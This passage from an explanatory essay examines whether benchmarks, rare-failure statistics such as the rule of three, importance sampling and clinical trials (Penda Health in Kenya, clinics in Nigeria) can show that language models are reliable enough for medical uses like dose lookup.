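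Some of the errors followed a pattern. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses and then rounded up to 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. An overall score in the high nineties would not have revealed this pattern.

These models all date from January 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), newer models succeed more consistently across repeated attempts on every benchmark studied except HealthBench, the set of health conversations. But current models can still fail at tasks people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) presents 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. These puzzles have little in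 common with looking up a dose, so they are weak evidence about safety-critical knowledge tasks.

Mistakes in the answer key or the grading can also make a strong model look weak. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to audit six physics benchmarks. On the three that drew on public sources, the physicists blamed the test or its automatic grader for 148 of the 152 apparent model errors they examined. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equal expression √6P/18. After corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. On a test of condensed matter theory, it rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

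Much of this increase is probably real, but the procedure favoured higher scores. On four of the six benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently got wrong on every attempt, so they could not have found questions where the model gave the same wrong answer as the answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which did not select questions by whether a model had failed them, closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

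Some benchmarks in other subjects have also had high error rates. Epoch AI's web page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42% of the items it checked from two logic datasets, and correcting them raised models' accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points.

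The finding closest to safety-critical work comes from *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), which reviewed public benchmarks for turning text into structured records and found a substantial number of wrong or inconsistent reference answers in every one. A model can therefore lose marks for copying the correct exposure limit from a safety sheet, or gain them for making the same mistake as the annotator.

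Flaws in a benchmark can change how models rank as well as their scores, which matters to anyone who mainly needs the ranking. *BenchMarker* (2026) ranked ten models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks before and after removing flawed questions. Removing questions with signs of contamination or shortcuts did not change the rankings, but removing badly written questions moved models by up to two places. The rankings changed more in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), which studied systems that turn ordinary questions into database queries. Its rankings before and after correction were only weakly correlated. A buyer can't know whether a benchmark's ranking is affected by errors until somebody has checked the answer key.

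### Whether better tests can fix the problem

Benchmark makers can fix most of these faults by defining the concepts they test, correcting their answer keys and using samples of real work instead of exam questions. Defenders of benchmarks can therefore accept nearly all of the criticism and use it to improve the benchmarks.

Some corrections have to be made again because benchmark makers often reuse older data. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a relabelling of ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures for testing image recognition. In newer tests derived from ImageNet, the error rate was 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as in the original. The paper also warns that a cleaner benchmark may make people overconfident, since correct labels do not address distribution shift. Gevers and Daelemans likewise found that revising common-sense benchmarks did not make them better at predicting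 results on other tests.

A more ambitious fix is to design the whole set of tests around the work. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) does this for medicine. The researchers drafted a list of medical tasks and asked 29 clinicians from 14 specialties to review it. The final list has 121 tasks, grouped into 22 subcategories and five broad categories. They then assembled 37 benchmarks, with at least one for every subcategory. Thirteen of the benchmarks were new, and 12 of those used real patient records. The researchers keep 14 of the datasets private, partly to prevent contamination.

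The nine models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, are all from 2024 or early 2025 and now out of date. The scores below range from 0 to 1.

| Category | Lowest to highest model score |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 |
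| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

The models were especially weak at calculating medical values from patient notes, writing database queries and assigning billing codes, and they were best at extracting specific information from notes. A single score for "medicine" would have hidden these differences. Results on general benchmarks were also an uncertain guide to performance on MedHELM. GPT-4o was at the 80th percentile on general benchmarks and the 56th on MedHELM, though with only nine models, a difference of one place in the ranking changes the percentile by 11 points.

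Part of the gap between categories may come from the scoring. A jury of three language models rated the clinical notes, while the administration tests compared each answer with a key. Desai and colleagues found that this difference in format affects which tests agree. DeepSeek R1's scores of 0.85 for notes and 0.61 for administration therefore do not necessarily mean that it was that much better at writing notes.

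The jury has been tested on only 56 answers, drawn from two of the benchmarks. Its agreement with clinicians' ratings of those answers was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, and the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.43. The jury therefore did about as well as a clinician would, but clinicians often disagree on this task. Coverage is also thin in places, since 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark each.

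MedHELM tests dosage accuracy, invented facts and bias, but it does not systematically measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A nurse needs that information to decide which answers to look up. MedHELM's makers also leave to future work a systematic assessment of harmful recommendations and tests of whether a model defers to a human expert when it is unsure. The models are tested without the clinicians who would use them. Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that tests of systems that carry out complex clinical work should cover their reasoning, the safety of the process and their use of resources, as well as their final answers.

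## The view that no affordable test can rule out rare, severe failures

Suppose the makers of a dosing benchmark correct every reference answer, keep the questions private and draw them from real requests on hospital wards. Safety engineers, who assess systems such as flight controls and nuclear reactor protection, would still object that the benchmark is too small to reveal rare, severe failures. Their objection rests on arithmetic that engineers worked out for ordinary software in the early 1990s.

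### The rule of three

Assume that a model fails on any given question with probability p, and that failing on one question makes it no more or less likely to fail on the next. The probability that it answers n questions without failing is then (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who has just seen n clean answers can't conclude that p is zero, but can rule out values so high that a clean run would have been a surprise. By convention, a surprise is something that would happen no more than 5% of the time. The highest value of p that the evaluator can't rule out is therefore the solution of

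(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

After 500 questions without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. No test of that length can give a better result, yet at 200 questions a day, a failure rate of 0.6% would mean more than one failure a day. To show that the failure rate is below some smaller value p, the evaluator needs about 3/p answers without a failure. The times in the table assume one pharmacist checks an answer every minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

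| Claim (95% confidence) | Clean answers needed | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 working days |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 months |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 25 years |

These figures assume that the test produces no failures. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. To show a failure rate below one in a million, an evaluator who saw one failure would need about 4.7 million questions instead of 3 million.

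The evaluator can choose what counts as a failure. If 500 answers contain ten harmless errors and no severe ones, the upper bound on the severe failure rate is still 0.6%, although the model got 2% of the questions wrong. Calculating this separate bound requires graders to record how serious each error is.

### Ultra-high dependability

The strictest requirements come from aviation, where some safety-critical equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours (a rate of 10^-9 per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that nobody could show in advance that complex software met such a requirement. They considered several kinds of evidence:

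- tests under realistic conditions;
- reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs;
- designs with backup or duplicate components;
- a record of good engineering practice.

Each kind of evidence could support claims only up to a certain level. Combining different kinds supported stronger claims, but these often fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. The researchers concluded that society could use such a system with limited confidence in its safety, do without it, or openly accept a less strict requirement.

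Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10^-9 probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every ten billion hours on average. Someone testing one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an expected 114 years, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

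Butler and Finelli also checked whether reliability growth models could reduce the testing time. In an earlier experiment, programmers had removed six bugs from a program, and its failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and calculated that the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that the last would have taken about 340,000 years of testing to find.

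Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has hundreds of thousands of chances to fail during a ten-hour flight. A system that receives one input a day has far fewer chances, and a tester who can run ten inputs a second could meet the same target in about 1.3 years. A model that looks up doses is closer to this second kind of system. An evaluator can run many copies at once and collect three million answers faster than nurses would ask the questions.

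However, someone must still decide whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli noted that this often takes longer than running the program, and the 25 years in the table above are all checking time. A second language model could do the checking, but its mistakes would limit what the test could show. If it caught half of the severe errors, the evaluator would need twice as many clean answers. If it shared a misconception with the model under test, it would miss every error of that kind, however long the test. False alarms would be less of a problem. A checker that wrongly flagged one correct answer in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 alarms, which a pharmacist could review in a week or two.

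### Replies to critics

The same difficulty came up with conventional software as computers became faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged that engineers could simulate far more operation than in 1993. But they pointed out that doubts about the test itself then matter more, such as whether the program that marks the outputs is completely trustworthy. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a failure probability of 10^-7 per demand, and the one for a proposed new British reactor needed 10^-9.

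Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 argument had drawn criticism from two directions. Some engineers thought that nobody should put probabilities on design faults, because demanding impossible numbers wastes money and encourages self-deception. Others used the argument to defend the existing approach, in which regulators approved aircraft software because its developers had followed a prescribed process. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the two groups disagreed about which practices lead to fewer accidents and could not settle this without estimating how likely accidents are. They thought it was useful to know, before a system goes into service, if a calculation gives engineers little reason for confidence.

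They also corrected supporters who wrongly cited them as showing that testing can never support a failure probability below 10^-4 or 10^-5. How low a failure probability can be claimed depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for.

In a later exchange about the assumptions behind the arithmetic, Daniels and Tudor criticised statistical testing of software and argued that nearly 30 years of safe flying showed that the aviation standards were sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agreed that the safety record was extraordinary. But they pointed out that engineers had only obtained this evidence by flying the aircraft, so it could not have justified high confidence before the first flight. They added that an argument from 30 years of experience is also statistical, but vaguer.

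According to the letter, the simple model assumes that the outcome of each trial is independent of the others and that the probability of failure stays the same throughout. The trials must also be a proper sample of the conditions of use. If a program's behaviour depends on the date, for example, a tester has to sample from all the dates on which people will use it. Littlewood and Strigini consider the two assumptions reasonable for reactor protection, where a year may pass between demands.

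These assumptions are harder to satisfy with a benchmark. Suppose an evaluator writes 50 questions and rewords each one ten times to make 500. If a model that gets one version right nearly always gets the other nine right, the 500 answers contain little more information than 50. The upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures is then about 6% instead of 0.6%. The failure probability can also change whenever the developer updates the model, so correct answers from last year's version are weaker evidence about this year's. And if staff on the wards ask a different mix of questions from the test, the bound does not apply to their mix.

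Conventional software has another advantage. Littlewood and Strigini note that careful development and mathematical proof can support the claim that a program has no faults and so will never fail. That claim is plausible for a reactor protection program of a few lines. An equivalent argument is hard to imagine for a language model that still makes ordinary mistakes, so more of the case for its safety has to come from trials.

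### What a clean result does establish

Many safety requirements are much less strict than aviation's. The software in Sizewell B's main protection system needed a failure probability of no more than 10^-3 per demand, because the station also had other protections, including a separate hard-wired system. According to Littlewood and Strigini, engineers eventually demonstrated this with high confidence through statistical testing. By the rule of three, about 3,000 trials without a failure would be enough to show it at 95% confidence.

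Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, makes a similar case for AI safety tests. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts and that it does so on 0.5%. The test has 520 prompts, as does AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. The probability of a clean result, meaning no harmful outputs, is about 0.5% for a model with the higher rate and about 7.4% for one with the lower rate. A clean result is therefore about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which makes it strong evidence against the higher one.

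Kaur concludes that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. In this case, both results favour the safer hypothesis. An evaluator would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 at that rate, so seeing only one also suggests a lower rate.

The evidence becomes much weaker as failures become rarer. If the two hypothesized failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate. If they are 1 in 100,000 and half that, it is about 0.3% more likely, which is almost no evidence.

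A hospital that would accept one wrong dose in 200 could therefore afford to test a model, since 600 answers without an error would be enough. The safety engineers' argument applies when the acceptable error rate is very low, and how low it should be depends on the consequences of an error.

### Accuracy and severity

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, whereas expected harm multiplies the probability of each kind of error by its cost and adds up the results:

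expected harm per question = p₁ × c₁ + p₂ × c₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of the first kind of error, c₁ is the harm it does, and so on. Two hypothetical models, A and B, both answer 98% of dosing questions correctly. All of model A's errors are trivial, such as a dose that is very slightly low. Most of model B's errors are trivial too, but one answer in 1,000 would kill the patient if a nurse acted on it. A trivial error counts as 1 unit of harm and a lethal one as 100,000.

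| Model | Accuracy | Trivial errors | Lethal errors | Expected harm per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 2.0% | 0% | 0.02 |
| B | 98% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 100.02 |

The models have the same benchmark score, but model B's expected harm is about 5,000 times as high. At 200 questions a day, a hospital using model B would receive about 73 lethal answers a year. A test of 500 questions would have a 61% chance of producing no lethal answers, and a test of 1,000 would have a 37% chance.

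People will disagree about the figure of 100,000. The exact figure doesn't affect this comparison, because model B is worse whenever a lethal error is given more weight than a trivial one. It could determine which model is better when one makes a few lethal errors and the other makes many moderately harmful ones. An evaluator who doesn't want to assign a numerical weight to a death can set a separate limit for each class of error, much as aviation regulators require certain failures to be extremely improbable.

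Severity also makes the sample-size problem worse. Suppose an evaluator tests model A on 3,000 questions and sees no lethal errors. By the rule of three, the true rate of lethal errors could be as high as 0.1%, so the model's expected harm could be anywhere from 0.02 to about 100. Even a lethal error rate of one in a million would add 0.1, five times the harm from all the trivial errors. The test measures the trivial errors quite precisely but provides very little information about the errors that could account for most of the harm.

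### Dangerous answers from models with near-perfect scores

Some severe failures are common enough for a small test to find. *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots* (Yesil, 2026) describes one such test, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. It examined the advice language models give caregivers about children's vision problems and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The two can be hard to tell apart because eye strain and inattention often occur together. A model can do harm by missing a warning sign of eye disease or by agreeing with a parent who plans to change a child's ADHD medication.

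The researchers screened ten model families with a 200-item benchmark and took the best four to the next stages: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B. Two clinicians rated each answer without knowing which model had written it, and a third settled disagreements.

| Stage | Correct answers | Safety failures |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised questions | 477 of 480 (99.4%) | 8 of 480 (1.7%) |
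| Complex scenarios | 339 of 360 (94.2%) | 13 of 360 (3.6%) |

On the standardised questions, there were eight safety failures but only three incorrect answers, so at least five of the unsafe answers must have been marked correct. An evaluator who checked only the 99.4% score and the answers marked wrong would have missed them.

In the complex scenarios, nine of the 13 safety failures came from the 120 answers to prompts the researchers designed to encourage risky advice. The failure rate was 7.5% for those answers, compared with 1.7% for the other 240. Real parents may use such wording more or less often than the researchers did, so neither figure is an estimate of the failure rate in actual use.

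The failures were also concentrated. All eight in the standardised stage came from two groups of related prompts, and all 13 in the other stage came from two basic scenarios. A parent whose question falls into one of these groups could face a much higher risk than average. If, hypothetically, the 480 answers came from 40 groups of 12, the two groups with failures would contain 24 answers, a third of them dangerous.

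Clustering also makes the overall rate less certain, because the result depends heavily on which groups the researchers happened to include. A similar test with different scenarios might have found no dangerous groups or five. Yesil reports that the study had too few failing groups to establish stable differences in safety between the four models. The results are good evidence that a model with a very high score can still give dangerous advice, but they don't reliably indicate how often a particular model does so. Yesil recommends strict safeguards for high-risk situations, such as a caregiver who wants to change a child's medication.

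### Looking for failures where they cluster

Clustering can also help evaluators, because if most of a model's failures come from a small set of inputs, they can find that set, test it heavily and adjust the estimated failure rate for the extra testing. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this for language models. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Ordinary random sampling would take ten million runs to measure a failure rate that low to within about 10% (one standard error).

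The researchers turned nine school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and produced about 100,000 versions of each problem. In one template, somebody is juggling a certain number of balls, some fraction of them are golf balls, and some fraction of the golf balls are blue. They asked a model each question several times and took its most common answer. They counted a failure if that answer was wrong or if there was a tie.

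They tested three small models and found that one value in a template often accounted for most of the failures:

- For gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, 82% of the failures in the juggling problem occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one example the model correctly worked out that there were 84 golf balls and then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.
- For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, 86% of the failures in a problem about sugar and water occurred when the ratio included one cup of water. The model treated the cup as 16 teaspoons, a conversion that the problem did not call for.
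- For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81% of the failures in another problem occurred when one of the numbers was 35. The model tended to get 35 × 43 wrong.

Majority voting made the pattern clearer because it removed mistakes that varied between attempts and left those the model repeated. Asking the same model several times is therefore a poor safeguard against repeated mistakes.

To measure the failure rate, the researchers used importance sampling, which means testing some inputs more often than they would normally occur and giving each of those results less weight. Suppose a troublesome value occurs in 2% of questions, and the model fails on 4% of the questions that contain it and never fails on any others. Its overall failure rate is 0.02 × 0.04, or 0.08%. An evaluator would expect less than one failure in 1,000 random questions.

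Now suppose that half of the 1,000 test questions contain the troublesome value. The evaluator can expect 20 failures among those 500 questions. The value is 25 times as common in the test as it should be, so each failure counts as only 1/25. The estimated rate is 20 × (1/25) ÷ 1,000, or 0.08%, which is the right answer and rests on 20 observed failures instead of one or none. In general, with N test questions,

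estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum over all questions z of f(z) × P(z)/Q(z)

Here f(z) is 1 if the model fails on question z and 0 otherwise, P(z) is the question's normal probability, and Q(z) is its probability in the test.

The evaluator doesn't know the troublesome values in advance, so the procedure has to find them.

1. Draw questions at random, giving every value of each name and number an equal chance.
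2. See which values occur in the questions that the model fails.
3. Make those values somewhat more likely in the next round.
4. Repeat for ten rounds.
5. Mix in some ordinary random questions, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, so that the test never completely ignores the rest.
6. Estimate the failure rate with the formula above.

In the best case, with Gemini on one template and 16 votes per question, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for an equally precise estimate. With four votes on the same template, there was almost no gain. Most gains were about twofold to twentyfold, and a few were negligible, mainly where failures were common and spread over many inputs.

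The estimates were precise enough to separate models that would score about the same on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, with 16 votes per question, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of questions, Gemini on 0.0328% and Qwen on 0.0614%. All three were more than 99.9% accurate, but in a million questions Qwen would make about 614 errors and gpt-oss-20b about 254. On a benchmark of 1,000 such questions, each model would average less than one error.

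These rates describe the majority answer from 16 attempts, whereas a nurse who asks once gets a single answer. The researchers expect the method to work less well for single answers, because random errors are harder to target. They also tested only small models, which larger ones have since surpassed, and they excluded combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure.

That last restriction reflects a basic limit of the method, which needs random sampling to find some failures before it can concentrate on them. If a model fails only on one unusual input in ten million, the early rounds will almost certainly miss it. For combinations with no failures in a million runs, Kim and colleagues could report only an upper bound of 0.00053% on the failure rate, based on the same reasoning as the rule of three but at a higher level of confidence.

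Researchers testing ordinary programs can sometimes avoid this limit by examining the code. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a safety monitor that can go wrong only when its input is 50 or more, which happens about once in 176 inputs. A logical solver proves that the program is correct for every smaller input, so the evaluator needs to sample only inputs of 50 or more. On programs whose failures are rare but concentrated, the method needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling. The method depends on the explicit branches in a program's code, and a language model has no comparable branches for a solver to examine.

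Ray and Thakkar also emphasise that finding one failure proves only that failure is possible, and that the failure rate depends on how often each input occurs in use. Kim and colleagues gave every value in their templates an equal chance, which is convenient for arithmetic problems. A hospital would need to replace those equal chances, P(z), with the frequencies of requests on its own wards.

For dose lookups, that may be feasible. A hospital can list the combinations of its drugs, patient weights, ages and routes of administration, take the frequency of each from past prescriptions, and compute the correct dose from the current guideline. A program could then mark millions of answers, and the search might reveal, for example, that a model tends to fail on one drug for children under ten kilograms. The hospital could block those requests, or the developer could use them as training data,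 as Kim and colleagues suggest. The method would be much harder to apply to the questions in the paediatric study, because nobody can list everything a worried parent might type, and the researchers needed at least two clinicians to judge each answer.

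## The view that reliability has to be shown in use

Many clinical researchers think that no test of a model alone can justify relying on it. Even if a hospital could check the model's answer to every question its nurses will ever ask about doses, it would learn how often the model is wrong, but not how often patients get the wrong dose. Nurses might misread a correct answer, catch a wrong one, or stop using the tool because it is slow. These researchers believe that justifying reliance on a model requires trials with real users, monitoring after release, and an argument written for one particular use.

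### Why the model is only part of what needs testing

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law in which benchmark success did not lead to usefulness in practice. One concerns a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, which is not a language model. It had done well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring what they call utility. In its simplest form,

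utility = what a user achieves with the system − what the same user achieves without it

They want evaluators to report this separately for each kind of user, goal and setting, because an average can hide harm to one group. A collection of failures can't show how common failure is, but the definition is useful because it makes the user part of the test.

Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has studied one such arrangement in unusual detail. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship but are not doctors. As an officer fills in the patient's electronic record, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The officer may ignore a yellow signal but must read a red one. The officer makes every decision.

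Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how much work went into the system around the model. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version ran in the background. During testing, closing one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing, so engineers changed the trigger. Penda also relaxed the criteria for red alerts about incomplete patient histories, since clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore them. Although a benchmark with no time limit would have favoured slower models that reason better about hard cases, Penda preferred a fast one, because advice is difficult to act on once the clinician has explained the plan to the patient.

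Training mattered too. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), clinicians with the tool initially left a red-alert problem uncorrected in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then began coaching clinicians, tracking their responses and praising those who used the tool well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. Penda had also fixed some technical faults during the first month, so coaching may not explain the whole fall. But the tool used GPT-4o throughout, so a test of GPT-4o alone could not have predicted the change.

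### The Penda studies

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly selected half of its clinicians. Then 108 physicians checked the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits for errors.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
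| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

Avoiding one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits lowers the error rate by about 5.5 percentage points. If that is a 16% reduction, roughly a third of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error. Despite this fall, when Penda's staff phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

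OpenAI paid for the study, advised Penda on the tool and employed seven of the paper's 18 authors, which is a good reason to want independent confirmation. Another weakness is that the physicians judged written records. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. When language models did the rating instead, the tool appeared even more effective. With GPT-4.1 as the rater, for example, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was 22%.

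*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial was cluster-randomised, with each clinical officer's patients assigned as a group rather than individually. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 officers at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases were failures. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which patients' clinicians had used the tool.

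Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial did not establish a benefit, because the interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher and so includes the possibility of no effect.

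The raw percentages slightly favour the group without the tool, while the adjusted figure favours the tool. This is probably because the clinics contributed very unequal numbers to the two groups. One clinic had 585 patients in the group without the tool and 90 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

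The tool did improve the records. The panel reviewed 2,000 of them, and with the tool the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% for the treatment plan and 68% for completeness. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that get better anyway. Better decisions might therefore make little measurable difference to outcomes.

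Clinicians also acted on only part of the advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases. An evaluation of the model's output alone would not have shown how clinicians responded to it.

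OpenAI had a smaller part in this trial, giving Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing the tool. It had no role in the trial's design, data, analysis or publication. Penda had chosen OpenAI's model before the company offered this help. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### Physicians who saw the same patients

Neither Penda study could show whether better records meant better care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues investigated this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025 (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Each patient went through the same steps.

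1. A community health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A physician examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
5. The physician rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

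The study included 660 patients and 21 health workers. During the first few weeks, a software error always showed physicians the original plan first, so the comparison of ratings uses only the 491 later patients.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians found errors in about 64% of the original plans, and the error rate in the revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 points, from 38.3%, but tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

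Laboratory results were also mixed. The revised plans added 27 anaemia tests, only one of which was positive. They dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the model had advised the health worker to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, which a benchmark would have marked correct. The health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug in the plan.

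Three academic physicians who had not met the patients also reviewed the written plans for 59 patients. Abaluck and colleagues had picked these patients because the on-site physician had judged the original plan especially harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The table shows how many percentage points the share of plans with each problem fell after the model's feedback.

| Problem with the plan | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians, same patients |
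|---|---|---|
| Any error | 15.8 | 3.6 |
| Risk of short-term harm | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Risk of long-term harm | 8.4 | 6.5 |

All three of the academics' figures are statistically significant, but none of the on-site physicians' are. With 59 patients, part of the gap could be due to chance. The academics may also have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academics, who had more training, thought the extra care the model recommended would do more good. But the on-site physicians had met the patients and could judge what the record left out. The reductions in error that Korom and colleagues reported came from reviewers in the academics' position, so those reductions are weaker evidence of better care than the percentages suggest.

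Abaluck and colleagues also checked whether the health workers could tell good advice from bad. They used another model, GPT-5, to classify each recommendation by whether it would bring the plan closer to the physician's. The health workers followed about 37% of the recommendations that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and the health workers said they would have referred 77% of the patients to a physician outside the study. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that people who are free to reject bad advice will usually do so.

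### Slow trials, replaced models and rare harm

The most common objection to this view is that trials take too long. The last patient joined the Kenyan trial in July 2025, and *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026. By then OpenAI had released several newer generations of models. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. The two Penda studies used different versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and May 2025.

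Waiting for a trial of every new version could also do harm, because hospitals would have to keep using older models that may make more mistakes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Its members include companies that develop these tools, but delay would still harm patients if the tools work.

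Some trial results may still hold after the model is replaced. For example, how often clinicians act on a red alert probably depends more on the alert's design and on coaching than on which model generated it. But nobody has shown this for AI Consult, and a new model could make different errors that clinicians are worse at noticing.

The second objection is that even a large trial can miss rare, severe harm. Patients in the Kenyan trial had 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalisations and six deaths), and the reviewers attributed none to the tool. The paper's abstract describes the assistance as safe, but its discussion includes the caveat that finding no difference is not evidence that the two groups were equally safe. By the rule of three, no tool-related events among 4,693 patients would still be compatible with a rate as high as about one in 1,560.

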